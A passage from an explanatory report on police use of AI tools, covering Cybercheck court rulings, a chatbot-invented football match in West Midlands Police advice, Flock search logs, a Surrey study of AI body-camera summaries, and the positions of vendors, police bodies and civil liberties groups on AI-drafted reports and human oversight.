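A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to a news summary by the National Criminal Justice Association. Trial judges in Ohio also excluded Cybercheck evidence when the defence could not get the software, but an appeals court reversed two of those decisions in September 2024.

The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed both exclusions on procedural grounds, without finding that Cybercheck worked. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the trial judge had excluded the evidence after giving prosecutors 48 hours to produce the software. The appeals court held that the judge should have first considered milder steps, such as postponing the trial so that someone could subpoena Mosher. A week later, as FindLaw's *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* records, the court reversed the second exclusion because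 the trial judge had used Google to try to reproduce the results, and judges may not investigate the facts themselves.

The *Carr* decision also left open whether Ohio prosecutors must hand over the code of a vendor that sells only to law enforcement, a question that matters for other AI tools. Prosecutors must hand over relevant material that is "reasonably available" to them, and the court acknowledged an argument that this includes such a vendor's code. If later courts reject that argument, each defendant will have to seek the code from the vendor separately.

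Defence lawyers with the time and money to hire experts and investigators exposed most of the problems with Cybercheck. In two other Ohio murder trials, the defence did not challenge Cybercheck, juries convicted, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. By then Mosher had testified that police had run about 24,000 searches, but Wired found only 13 cases in which prosecutors had planned to use the reports at trial. If the other searches influenced investigations, few defence lawyers would have known.

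### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised officials in Birmingham on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's intelligence report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The error came from a general-purpose chatbot, and anyone could have caught it by checking a fixture list. The officials barred the supporters.

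The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft Copilot. The same week, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the home secretary that confirmation bias had affected the force's advice, and he listed the invented match among the advice's inaccuracies. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired days later.

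The invented match was one of several errors, and the officials might have barred the supporters without it. The force had also exaggerated what happened when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, an error people can make without AI. Cooke's finding of bias suggests that no one caught the invented match because officers who already favoured a ban had little reason to question a detail that supported it.

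With a record of AI use, the chief constable could have found out where the match came from before he gave Parliament the wrong explanation. The record would not have made the officers more sceptical.

### What licence plate logs revealed

Licence plate readers offer the longest public test of search logs. Flock Safety's roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and store the images in databases that police across the country can search. An officer normally enters a reason for each search, and the company keeps a permanent log.

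In 2025, 404 Media obtained logs of Flock camera searches from police in Danville, Illinois, which included searches by other agencies. Local officers had given reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration agency, although Flock had no contract with ICE at the time. 404 Media also found that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman and recorded that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. EFF later analysed more than 12 million logged searches and found that officers had looked for vehicles in connection with protests.

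Outsiders could find these searches because the officers had written down a revealing reason. In many other entries, officers wrote only "investigation" or something equally vague, and a journalist who searches the log for "protest" will not find them. An officer who knows a search is improper can also type a false reason. The number of suspicious searches found this way is therefore a minimum.

Supervisors can still detect some misuse from logs when officers don't give honest reasons for their searches. If one officer looks up the same car every few days for months, a supervisor can see the pattern and ask for the case file. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to using police databases and Flock cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals, The Spokesman-Review reported. Flock says that misuse is rare and that its logs help departments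 investigate it. To establish how rare it is, departments would need to regularly check a sample of searches against real cases.

A log for an evidence-search tool has to contain more than a log of number plate searches, where the plate shows whom the officer was looking for. If a detective asks a language model who had a motive to kill the victim, the log should contain her exact question, the answer, and the passages the software retrieved. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the software named someone else first. Mark43 says it keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity, but the description in The Spokesman-Review does not cover their contents.

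### A test on British police video

In *From Weapons to Events*, published in November 2026, Mustafa and Husain of the University of Surrey tested whether AI descriptions of police footage match the recordings. They used 27 publicly released body-camera videos from 16 British forces, totalling 118 minutes. Each AI system had to transcribe the speech, label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and list events such as arrests or Taser use with their start and end times.

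They compared three general AI models from 2026 with their own hybrid system, which joins one program for images and another for sound. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted every system's events into 16 types. The researchers measured four main things:

- **Word errors** are mistakes in the transcript, relative to the number of words in a transcript that people had corrected.
- **Speaker errors** are lines of speech that the system attributed to the wrong kind of person or missed.
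- **The event score**, known as F1, combines how many real events a system found with how many of its reported events were right. A perfect score is 100. To count as right, an event needed the correct type and a roughly correct time.
- **Unsupported events** are those that the recording does not clearly show or make audible.

| System | Word errors | Speaker errors | Event score | Unsupported events |
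|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hybrid | 5.7% | 27.7% | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 60.6 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 49.7 | 29.5% |

The hybrid transcribed most words correctly but misidentified more than a quarter of the speakers. A detective could read an accurate transcript of a threat and believe the wrong person made it. At the hybrid's rate of unsupported events, a summary of 20 events would contain nearly three unsupported ones on average. If errors were independent, only about one such summary in 20 would contain none.

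The event score does not show how many events the systems missed, which is what a detective most needs to know about a search tool. A score of 63.1 could mean that the hybrid found 63 per cent of the events and 63 per cent of its reports were right, or that it found only 46 per cent of the events but all its reports were right. Scores were lowest, between 37.8 and 49.7, on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, so a summary of a protest may be especially unreliable.

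Another AI model judged which events had support. Two people tested this model by labelling 100 events without knowing which system had produced them. They found 25 to be unsupported or doubtful, and the AI judge caught 24 of these. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and the judge could plausibly miss as many as one in five such events.

Mustafa and Husain make clear that the test is a pilot. Most of the videos came from news outlets and showed serious incidents, and the models' training data may have included coverage of them. AI models also drafted the answer key, which people then corrected, so it may omit events that those models missed. The hybrid's lead over Gemini is small, and the hybrid's designers developed their prompts using the same videos. Newer models may do better. Even so, the test measured whether the output was true to the recording, which earlier studies of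 AI tools for body-camera footage had not done.

The same paper also covers an easier task, matching photographs of knives with a catalogue of 543 types. Police across Britain have used the researchers' KnifeHunter system for this. Its score for ranking the right type near the top was 85.7 per cent on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 per cent on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. But an analyst can compare the knife directly with the suggested match, so Mustafa and Husain consider it enough for a person to confirm each match. For the video systems, they want someone to check every statement against the footage before police use it.

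### Making the answers checkable

The simplest control is a link from each statement in a summary to the page or moment in the recording that supports it. JusticeText, a tool for defence lawyers, already matches its searchable transcripts with the video, according to Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders* (2024). In the Surrey test, every event came with a time interval. A detective who opens the link can quickly find an invented statement or a wrong speaker. But she may not open it, and Mustafa and Husain warn that a link can make a false statement look checked, although they did not test how reviewers behave.

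Checking links also won't reveal evidence that the software left out. One remedy is a second search by someone with a different aim. Public defenders can give JusticeText a theory of the case, and it looks for moments that support or undermine it. A detective could do the same with her own theory. A defence lawyer with the full recordings is more likely to think of a question that finds the missing evidence, but if both sides search the same faulty transcript, they will both miss the words it got wrong.

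#### Testing before buying

Police have run paid trials, though often in live cases where nobody knew the right answer. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation signed a $30,000 trial contract for Cybercheck and submitted more than a dozen cases. Many produced no results, some leads came to nothing, and one report included an email address that the provider said had never existed. The bureau sensibly decided not to sign another contract, but it had already used the tool in real investigations.

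A department could learn more from closed cases. To test a search tool, it could take a case in which detectives had listened to every call and count how many of the important calls the software found. To test a tool like Cybercheck, it could enter a false date or the name of someone who was in jail at the time. Malarcik discovered the problem with the Mendoza report through an accidental version of that test. The department should choose cases with little press coverage, because the software might otherwise find the answer in a newspaper.

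#### Searches that pointed to someone else

In Aurora, Colorado, Cybercheck's staff were "adamant" that they had identified the killer of a 13-year-old, but a detective thought someone else was more likely. When he told them, they suggested that the two suspects might have been driving around together. The detective doubted this because one had shot at the other's house several times.

If police charged the detective's suspect, his lawyer would want to know that a tool the police had paid for had named another person. The lawyer could use this even if the tool was unreliable, perhaps by asking why the police had trusted it in other cases. The duty to disclose favourable evidence may already cover the tool's report, but it only helps if the police keep the report and tell the prosecutor about it. The Policing Project's *Police disclosure of ai* argues for disclosure when police use AI to generate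 leads or gather evidence, as well as when they use it to write reports.

This control has barely been tried for evidence-search tools. Detroit gives prosecutors its face recognition forms, and some states require notice of face recognition searches. California's law on AI-drafted reports does not cover a detective's searches. Utah's broader law seems to cover an AI summary that becomes a police record, but not an answer that a detective reads and closes without saving.

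#### Evidence from somewhere else

The rule that a face recognition match is only a lead can apply to these tools too, and some police have treated Cybercheck reports that way. A sergeant in South Elgin, Illinois, received a report that placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, but he could not use it to get a search warrant because the company supplied nothing to support it. Wired lists this among the cases in which Cybercheck appears to have been accurate. The missing records may have kept the police from using a good lead, as well as making bad leads hard to expose.

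In support of Cybercheck, prosecutors in Akron's county told Wired that it had found some of the same things as the detectives in the cases that went to trial. This overlap would be good evidence if the detectives and the software had worked separately, but in Mendoza's case, the police already suspected him and asked whether Cybercheck could place him at the scene. When a detective gives a tool her suspect, a result that matches her suspicion adds very little evidence. She needs evidence that neither her question nor the tool's data could have influenced, such as a fingerprint or a witness who has not heard the suspect's name.

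## Where police bodies, vendors and civil liberties groups stand

Nearly every organisation with a public position on AI police tools wants a person to check the output. They disagree about what else a department must do, who should write the rules, and whether any check is enough for some tools. Many have something at stake, such as sales, police budgets or the outcome of a client's case.

### What the vendors promise

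Axon sells Draft One, so it benefits from conditions on the software's use that its customers can easily meet. Axon's *A closer look at Draft One*, an undated customer article published by late 2024, calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop". The officer fills in the blanks, edits the draft and signs it, and supervisors and clerks then review the report. The audit trail shows that the officer used Draft One, and Axon supplies wording for a footer that discloses this.

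Axon also limits Draft One to minor incidents and charges by default, but departments can change this. According to the ACLU's white paper, company executives have said publicly that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most were using the tool on all incidents.

Axon tells departments worried about the courts that officers already sign reports they did not write. Many dictate their reports by phone and approve the text, and others fill in templates. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because officers choose the facts when they dictate a report or fill in a template, whereas Draft One selects them from the recording.

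Truleo's process is similar. According to a Justice Department description quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, officers using either product review the draft, fill in missing details, and sign a report that ends with an AI disclosure. The committee also noted that both companies say they comply with the FBI's security policy for criminal justice data.

Both vendors have also claimed time savings that would leave little time for careful review. The Federation of American Scientists memo names Truleo and Axon among the companies claiming savings of 80 to 90 per cent. At that rate, a report that normally takes an hour would take 6 to 12 minutes, including the officer's review.

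### Police organisations that accept the tools

The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), a professional body for police leaders, has been cautious. In *President's Message*, his April 2025 column as the association's president, Walker said that officers must ensure the accuracy and context of AI-drafted reports. He cited the Manchester trial, which found no time savings, and called for more research and strong policies. He also warned elected officials that AI would not relieve them of the duty to fund the police properly.

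Walker announced a working group to develop guidelines, but his column is not formal IACP policy. The IACP sets out formal policy in resolutions, which it describes as guiding statements for its work. No title from 2023 to 2026 listed on its *Resolutions* page mentions AI, although the association has taken positions on digital licence plates and cryptocurrency cash machines.

Speakers at the IACP's 2025 conference urged agencies to be careful when buying AI, Police1 reported. Under their checklist, each agency would decide for itself whether a tool needed human oversight and who would be accountable for an incorrect result.

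Some police leaders want to settle those questions first. The Future Policing Institute, another American group, published principles for AI based on the profession's existing code of ethics. According to HSToday's *Future Policing Institute Releases Guiding Principles for AI in Law Enforcement*, the aim was to provide a foundation "before courts, advocacy groups, or legislators define their own rules".

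The National Policing Institute also prefers rules from within the profession. In June 2026 it called for a national strategy written by practitioners, without a federal mandate. Its president said policing lacked preparation, "not prohibition, not regulation against the use of AI". The institute wants departments to first train the staff who buy software, then commanders and supervisors. Buyers come first because the contract settles who controls the data and what performance the vendor must deliver.

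The institute asks more of human review than Axon or Walker does, and an officer's signature alone would not meet its standard. It calls the "human in the loop" a design question, meaning that a department must decide where in the process the review happens, who is responsible for a wrong output, and how to document the review. It warns that without these decisions, review will become nominal as people get used to the software.

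The institute's advice on where to begin is less convincing. It recommends low-risk internal uses, including scheduling and "documentation support". It also lists report writing among the areas where AI is mature enough to deliver value now. But report writing carries more risk than scheduling, because a police report can keep someone in jail. One participant in the institute's San Francisco meeting wanted a scale of AI risk, modelled on the scales police use for force, with face recognition ranked above translation. The advice would be more useful if the institute said where report drafting belongs on that scale.

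#### One kind of AI that a police group rejects

The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which represents officers, supports all three kinds of tool covered here, subject to mandatory audits, clear policies and training. Its research brief, *Advancing Policing* (August 2025), also calls for departments to negotiate with officers' unions before introducing new technology. For face recognition, the brief gives the example of a California officer who in 2019 used a missing child's photograph to find online advertisements showing her, which led to her rescue. For report writing, it repeats a claim that Draft One cuts writing time by more than 60 per cent, but it does not mention the Manchester trial.

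PORAC does, however, oppose software that predicts police misconduct or investigates officers. It calls the use of such tools a violation of basic labour rights, because they have "no understanding of the actual decisions officers are forced to make in the field".

PORAC therefore judges AI used on the public by its oversight but rejects all AI used on officers. An internal investigator could review a misconduct tool's findings just as an officer reviews a drafted report, which would weaken any argument by PORAC that only the drafting tool leaves the decision to a person. Both kinds of software also lack any understanding of people's decisions, whether the suspect's or the officer's.

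### Departments that hold back

In December 2025 the San Diego police told officers not to use any AI program that the department had not specifically authorised. It had authorised none for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*, which relied on a local broadcaster's copy of the order. The department could approve a program at any time, so the order is less final than the headline suggests, though the article mentions no test for lifting it.

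The San Diego County Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, has taken almost the opposite approach. Its technology team has about 80 people, and one deputy built a program over two weekends that transcribes interviews. The National Policing Institute presents this as a success because the office controls its own data and expects to pay less than $100,000 a year. Building software in-house avoids a vendor's trade secrets, but the institute gives no accuracy figures, and an agency that builds its own tool still needs someone else to test it.

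Other departments accept AI drafts only for lesser incidents. Oklahoma City police showed the software to local prosecutors, who advised caution, and then did not use it for reports on arrests, felonies or violent crimes. In *Faster police reports, less paperwork*, Davis, a police lieutenant in Covina, California, recommends a similar start. He also wants departments to consult prosecutors first and officers to disclose every use of AI. He concedes that more human oversight may reduce the time saved.

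Anchorage, Manchester and Summit County declined to buy AI report-writing tools after trials showed disappointing savings. None rejected AI-drafted reports in principle, so a faster or cheaper product might change their minds. Connecticut's police chiefs' association and State Police went further by backing the state's moratorium, accepting that testing and rules should come before use.

Canada's RCMP also began with a limited pilot in ten detachments. However, a pilot is not a stated position on the tool, and a force can run one while already expecting to buy it.

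### A national centre in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have common principles for AI use, which American departments lack. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the heads of British forces, published a covenant requiring AI use to be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from the British research centre CENTRIC, describes one of its principles as "Maximum Transparency by Default".

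The covenant was already two years old when West Midlands Police used a chatbot's invented football match and its chief constable told Parliament that the force had not used AI. Principles did not ensure that a force knew how its own staff were using the software. More detailed documents followed. College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025) links to national guidance on building AI tools, as well as a checklist and a playbook from the NPCC. (APPs are the college's official statements of professional practice.)

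In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that grew out of the NPCC's work on AI. It has around 50 employees and £75 million in funding over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. When the government announced the centre in January, the funding figure was £115 million. Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* said the centre would offer forces only tools that met its strict standards, and that a public registry would show people how their local force uses AI.

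This is a stronger form of conditional acceptance than most American bodies propose, because someone other than the vendor or the buyer tests the tool. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* says that up to ten forces will try tools that sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence during 2026–27, and that all forces will receive them in 2027. This timetable puts pressure on that testing, because the government has announced the national roll-out before the trials have reported. If the tools miss too much, the centre will have to tell ministers to delay a programme that they expect to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers.

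The Home Office also says that software took three hours to review 800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case and helped to produce an early guilty plea. The plea suggests that the software found something useful but doesn't show what it missed, which the trials will need to measure.

The same investment programme pays for 40 more live face recognition units, tripling the current number. These units compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. A match can lead police to stop someone on the spot, without the slower investigation that should follow a search with a still photograph.

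The police are expanding some uses of AI and pausing others, including using generative AI to prepare court statements. In August 2026, the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced that PoliceAI would open a Copilot Centre of Excellence that autumn to share prompts and lessons. Those lessons should include the error the Copilot chatbot made when it gave West Midlands Police a reference to a match that never took place.

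### Who lobbied on California's SB 524

California's public defenders wanted police to disclose when AI drafts a report, and their association sponsored SB 524, the state's law on such reports. The association told legislators that prosecutors usually do no investigation of their own and rely almost entirely on police reports. It also complained that police were largely keeping their use of Draft One secret. It did not ask for a ban, although public defenders' clients have the most to lose from a false report, and it described the bill's requirements as minimal.

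The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, also accepted the technology. He said the bill would build transparency without impairing police use of AI. After the governor signed it, he warned about hallucinations but added that AI was reducing the time police spent on reports, according to his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*.

In July 2025, the California Police Chiefs Association and PORAC both opposed the bill. PORAC was concerned about the costs and the stigma of a label. It also feared that a department might treat an officer's mistake in documenting AI use as deliberate, and discipline her or accuse her of falsifying a report. It said the bill risked "confusing innovation with misconduct".

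By 8 September the Senate's floor analysis listed only two opponents, the sheriffs of Riverside and San Bernardino counties. The legislature had narrowed the bill by then, which may have satisfied the larger groups. But an Assembly floor analysis of the same September text still printed PORAC's letter, including its objection to a requirement, since removed, to keep all drafts, so it is unclear whether PORAC withdrew its opposition.

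PORAC's complaint about cost also looks weak beside the legislature's estimate. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that the state's roughly 600 agencies could spend more than $150,000 in total, or about $250 each. That is a rough minimum, and it may not count the time officers spend complying. But PORAC's own brief, published while the bill was pending, called for mandatory audits. SB 524 requires a record of who used the software but does not require audits of reports, so in this respect PORAC opposed a milder measure than it had proposed.

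No vendor appears on either side in the July or September lists, including Axon, Truleo and newer firms such as Code Four. This does not mean the industry was neutral, since a company can influence a bill without registering a position. Axon had an obvious reason to dislike the requirement to save drafts, because its product manager had described saved drafts as a source of "disclosure headaches". The ACLU is also missing from both lists. EFF and New York University's Policing Project are among the supporters in the September list.

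### Groups that want rules first

EFF urged legislators to pass SB 524 even though it doubted that police should trust Axon's Draft One software. Independent researchers had been unable to test how the tool handles sarcasm, remarks out of context, or people who speak languages other than English. EFF also worried that Axon could spread it quickly by bundling it with the body cameras many departments already buy. EFF called the bill a first step that would not solve all the problems.

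After the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that the country would need to consider more comprehensive regulation "and perhaps even prohibition", so its support for the law does not mean it approves of the tool. Labels and saved drafts would help EFF learn how police use AI, and it could cite the findings in a later campaign for a ban.

The Policing Project seems more willing to accept AI if departments follow rules. It appears to have published *Police AI Policies*, a model policy with ten provisions and no named author. The policy covers face recognition, investigative software and AI-drafted reports, but not spelling and grammar tools. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer to publish a yearly list of its AI systems and respond to people who say a system has harmed them.

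The model policy's most useful provision would require police to tell prosecutors whenever they used AI in an investigation that led to a prosecution, even if it only generated a lead. A detective would have to name the system and describe what it did. Lawyers were unaware of many face recognition and Cybercheck searches because the results never appeared in court, and the provision would require police to disclose such searches.

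For AI-drafted reports, the policy requires only a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy, much like Utah's law. It doesn't require departments to keep the first draft, although the Policing Project supported a bill that did. Another provision requires agencies to keep personal data for the shortest practicable time. Since a draft contains personal data, a department might take this as a reason to delete it unless state law requires keeping it. The yearly audit checks logs for breaches of the policy, so it could catch an unauthorised search but not a false sentence in a report.

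### Why the ACLU rejects AI-drafted reports

The ACLU does not think better rules would be enough. Its white paper, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), gives four reasons.

**Errors, bias and privacy.** Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, argues that some hallucinations will get past officers in practice, even though careful officers could ideally correct them. Bias may be harder to notice, because a model can slant a narrative without stating anything false. Extra training on one type of police report could also distort how the model describes an unusual incident. He adds that no privacy law governs what a model's operator does with the text it receives, so police depend on contracts that can change. Axon answers that it never shares the data with public AI services.

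**Lost evidence.** An officer's memory and her camera's recording are two sources of evidence. Stanley argues that if software writes the report from the recording, the court has only the recording and a summary of it, and reading the summary may alter what the officer remembers. The draft could also help excuse an illegal search. If an officer searches a car without good reason and the microphone picks up a remark about drugs that she never heard, the draft may include the remark, making it look like her reason for the search.

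A vendor's hidden instructions could tell the model to avoid portraying an officer as violating the Constitution, without the public knowing. Stanley has no evidence that any vendor has done this. He argues more broadly that vendors have a commercial reason to design the software for one side of a criminal case, because their customers are police rather than defendants.

Stanley takes up Andrew Ferguson's argument that officers lose a useful discipline when AI drafts their reports, because writing a report makes them account for their use of power. Stanley adds that a supervisor can see from a report whether the officer who wrote it understands the legal limits. The argument applies even if every sentence in the AI's draft is true.

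Disclosure laws could resolve much of the complaint about secrecy, and testing could show how serious the errors are. The arguments about evidence and discipline, however, concern how the officer makes her report, so they would apply even if the model were perfectly accurate. They are the main reason the ACLU's conclusion differs from EFF's, although the two groups share most of their criticisms.

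The ACLU rejects software that composes an officer's account for her, a narrower position than the paper's title suggests. Stanley would accept a system in which the officer records a spoken account, software transcribes and lightly tidies it, and the department keeps the audio. The officer would still have to supply the facts and explain her reasons, and a lawyer could compare the report with what she said. If the tidying used generative AI, California would still require a label on the report.

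Stanley also warns that AI could increase the number of injustices in minor cases, where a report may be the only account apart from the defendant's. By contrast, Axon's default settings and Davis's advice both treat minor incidents as the safe place to start.

In 2026 the ACLU also argued that police have little reason to accept the risks of these tools if they do not save time or improve reports. It quoted Adams, the criminologist, who said that no independent evaluation supported vendors' claims to police departments. His evidence included studies from other fields, in which AI made experienced software developers 19 per cent slower and saved clinicians about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The ACLU's argument depends on the products tested so far, and it might no longer hold if a better product saved time or improved reports.

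The follow-up also claims that some problems, such as the contamination of officers' memories, are "not even theoretically solvable". That is too strong, because the white paper itself says that officers should give their statement before they see any video or other evidence. A department could apply the same rule to an AI draft, as Adams proposed.

The ACLU would prefer that police stop using face recognition, but in Detroit, where police already had the technology, it helped secure a settlement that set strict conditions on its use.

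### Positions by type of tool

The table uses three categories: conditional acceptance, a pause until someone has tested the tool, and rejection of the whole class of tools. A dash means that none of the statements described above covers that tool, though the party may have taken a position elsewhere. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American membership body for police executives, has a dash for every tool.

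| Party | Report drafting | Face recognition | Evidence search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | Conditional acceptance | — | — |
| Truleo | Conditional acceptance | — | — |
| IACP (its president in 2025) | Conditional acceptance | — | — |
| Police Executive Research Forum | — | — | — |
| National Policing Institute | Conditional acceptance | — | — |
| PORAC | Conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance |
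| San Diego police | Pause, with no known test | Barred unless authorised | Barred unless authorised |
| Connecticut police chiefs and State Police | Pause until tested | — | — |
| Police in England and Wales | Pause on court statements; otherwise conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance, with trials under way |
| RCMP | Pilot, but no stated position | — | — |
| California Public Defenders Association | Conditional acceptance | — | — |
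| Policing Project (model policy) | Conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Conditional acceptance |
| EFF | Conditions for now, with prohibition left open | — | — |
| ACLU | Rejection as a class, except for transcribed dictation | Rejection as a class, with strict conditions as second best | — |

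## Should a tool be judged by its oversight?

Conditional acceptance rests on the view that the public should decide whether to accept a tool based on its oversight rather than its type, because two departments can run the same software with very different review, records and audits. Supporters seldom state this view explicitly.

The recommendation to judge a tool by its oversight assumes that good oversight greatly reduces the harmful errors that reach prosecutors and judges. It also requires that outsiders can tell good oversight from bad. If a city council can't tell whether a department checks its drafts or only says it does, the council has to take the department's word for it.

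### The case for judging the arrangement

Reports that officers write themselves also contain errors, so the fair comparison is between an officer with the software and the same officer without it. Associated Press' *Judge's blistering opinion details use of force in Chicago-area immigration crackdown* reports that Judge Ellis repeatedly used body-camera footage to refute the government's accounts, including use-of-force reports, in the Chicago immigration case. One agent reported that he waited "a considerable amount of time" before using tear gas. Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* quotes her finding that he rolled the canister towards protesters without giving them a chance to comply.

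Software may have written some of these accounts. Ellis's footnote about ChatGPT begins "To the extent that agents use ChatGPT", as quoted by Above the Law (2025), so Ellis left open how many reports it affected. But agents can write a false report without a language model. An AI draft can also include a detail that an officer missed. The Associated Press reported that one draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which the Oklahoma City sergeant did not remember hearing a colleague mention.

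Rejecting a whole class of tools also treats very different uses alike. A mistake in a report on a stolen bicycle may delay an insurance claim, while the same mistake in a report on a shooting may send someone to prison. A face search for a missing child carries different risks from a search for a shoplifter. Under the thesis, a department can accept one use and refuse another, even if both involve the same product.

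### Officers who use chatbots anyway

Shannon Belanger, a detective in Broward County, Florida, makes a more practical argument in *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent* (Police1, 2026). He thinks officers still use AI under a ban but stop being open about it. He imagines an overloaded officer with no approved tool who pastes his narrative into a public chatbot on his phone. The chatbot changes the meaning of a key passage without the officer noticing, and confidential details leave the department's secure systems.

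Police leaders say that officers use unapproved AI tools. Chief David Norris of Menlo Park, California, told Police1's *Generative AI 101 for police leaders* that his department had early concerns about officers "freelancing" with AI for report writing. Several people at the National Policing Institute's San Francisco meeting had discovered unapproved AI in their agencies' work processes. Dowd, the retired New Jersey chief, writes that some officers use general AI platforms to organise notes or structure complex reports. According to Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing*, many of these officers want to work more efficiently and do not mean to defy policy.

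None of these accounts shows how common the practice is. They are also weak evidence about the effect of bans, because the best-documented cases come from agencies with no known ban. Axios reported that Seattle's police had no AI policy of their own, and the sergeant who used ChatGPT for internal reports was cleared of wrongdoing. In the Chicago case, Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, found it unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security had any guidelines on agents' use of AI.

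Belanger contrasts two officers. The overloaded one uses a chatbot to rewrite a narrative, while the other has an approved internal assistant that checks a narrative the officer has already written against the elements of the offence. The two cases differ in software and task as well as policy, so the contrast doesn't show that better rules would make the same tool safe.

His argument is also a poor reason to buy a program like Draft One. A department could prohibit public chatbots, as the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends, and still give officers secure dictation or a grammar checker. Researchers could test whether an approved drafting tool reduces secret chatbot use by anonymously surveying officers in departments that adopt one at different times.

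### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan challenges the assumption that people can oversee these systems. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful".

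Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong.

Green also argues that the rules do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, it needs to be accurate, and a judge's discretion does not make it accurate.

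The lead-only rule for face recognition avoids this contradiction. Under the rule, a match may change whom detectives investigate but cannot by itself justify an arrest. In practice, the rule fails when detectives do not look for other evidence.

A defender of officer review can also reply that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In those cases, an official has to check a program that agencies adopted because it predicts better than people do. An officer who reads a draft, however, was at the scene and has information that the software lacks. Green also allows that better design could help. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Adams's proposal that officers record their own account before seeing the draft follows the same principle,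 but it has not been tested.

This reply is much less convincing for evidence search. The detective has no memory of the material, so Green's objection applies to her almost in full.

### The officer as a crumple zone

Even if officers could catch most errors, they might take the blame for errors that others made likely. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of technology they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

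Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one of the tanks, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Vendors describe report drafting similarly. If the software has done its job once it delivers a draft for the officer to approve, every error in the signed report is the officer's.

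Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, accuses Axon of setting this trap. Axon promises officers "instant answers" about department policy from another of its products, Policy Chat, but a notice tells them always to verify the answer with the official source. Officers must either give up the convenience or risk relying on a wrong answer.

An officer has more control over her report than the operators had over the reactor because she can rewrite every sentence, so she deserves some blame if she signs it without reading it. But her control in practice depends on the department. Under one of Axon's default settings, some users can generate drafts but not watch the footage. A sergeant who expects every report in ten minutes also limits how carefully an officer can check it.

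Good records can help people assign blame correctly. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the computer instead of the technicians, partly because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A saved first draft could similarly show that an error came from the AI tool rather than the officer, though she might still end up on a prosecutor's Brady list.

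Stanley's best historical example arguably supports the thesis he rejects. By his account, American B-17 crews in the Second World War lost more than 400 bombers in nearly identical crash landings because exhausted pilots confused two levers that looked the same and sat close together. Giving the levers different shapes almost ended the problem without any need to scrap the bomber. He still thinks police should not use AI for reports, because he expects many people to skip the checking whatever the rules require.

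### Harms that survive a perfect review

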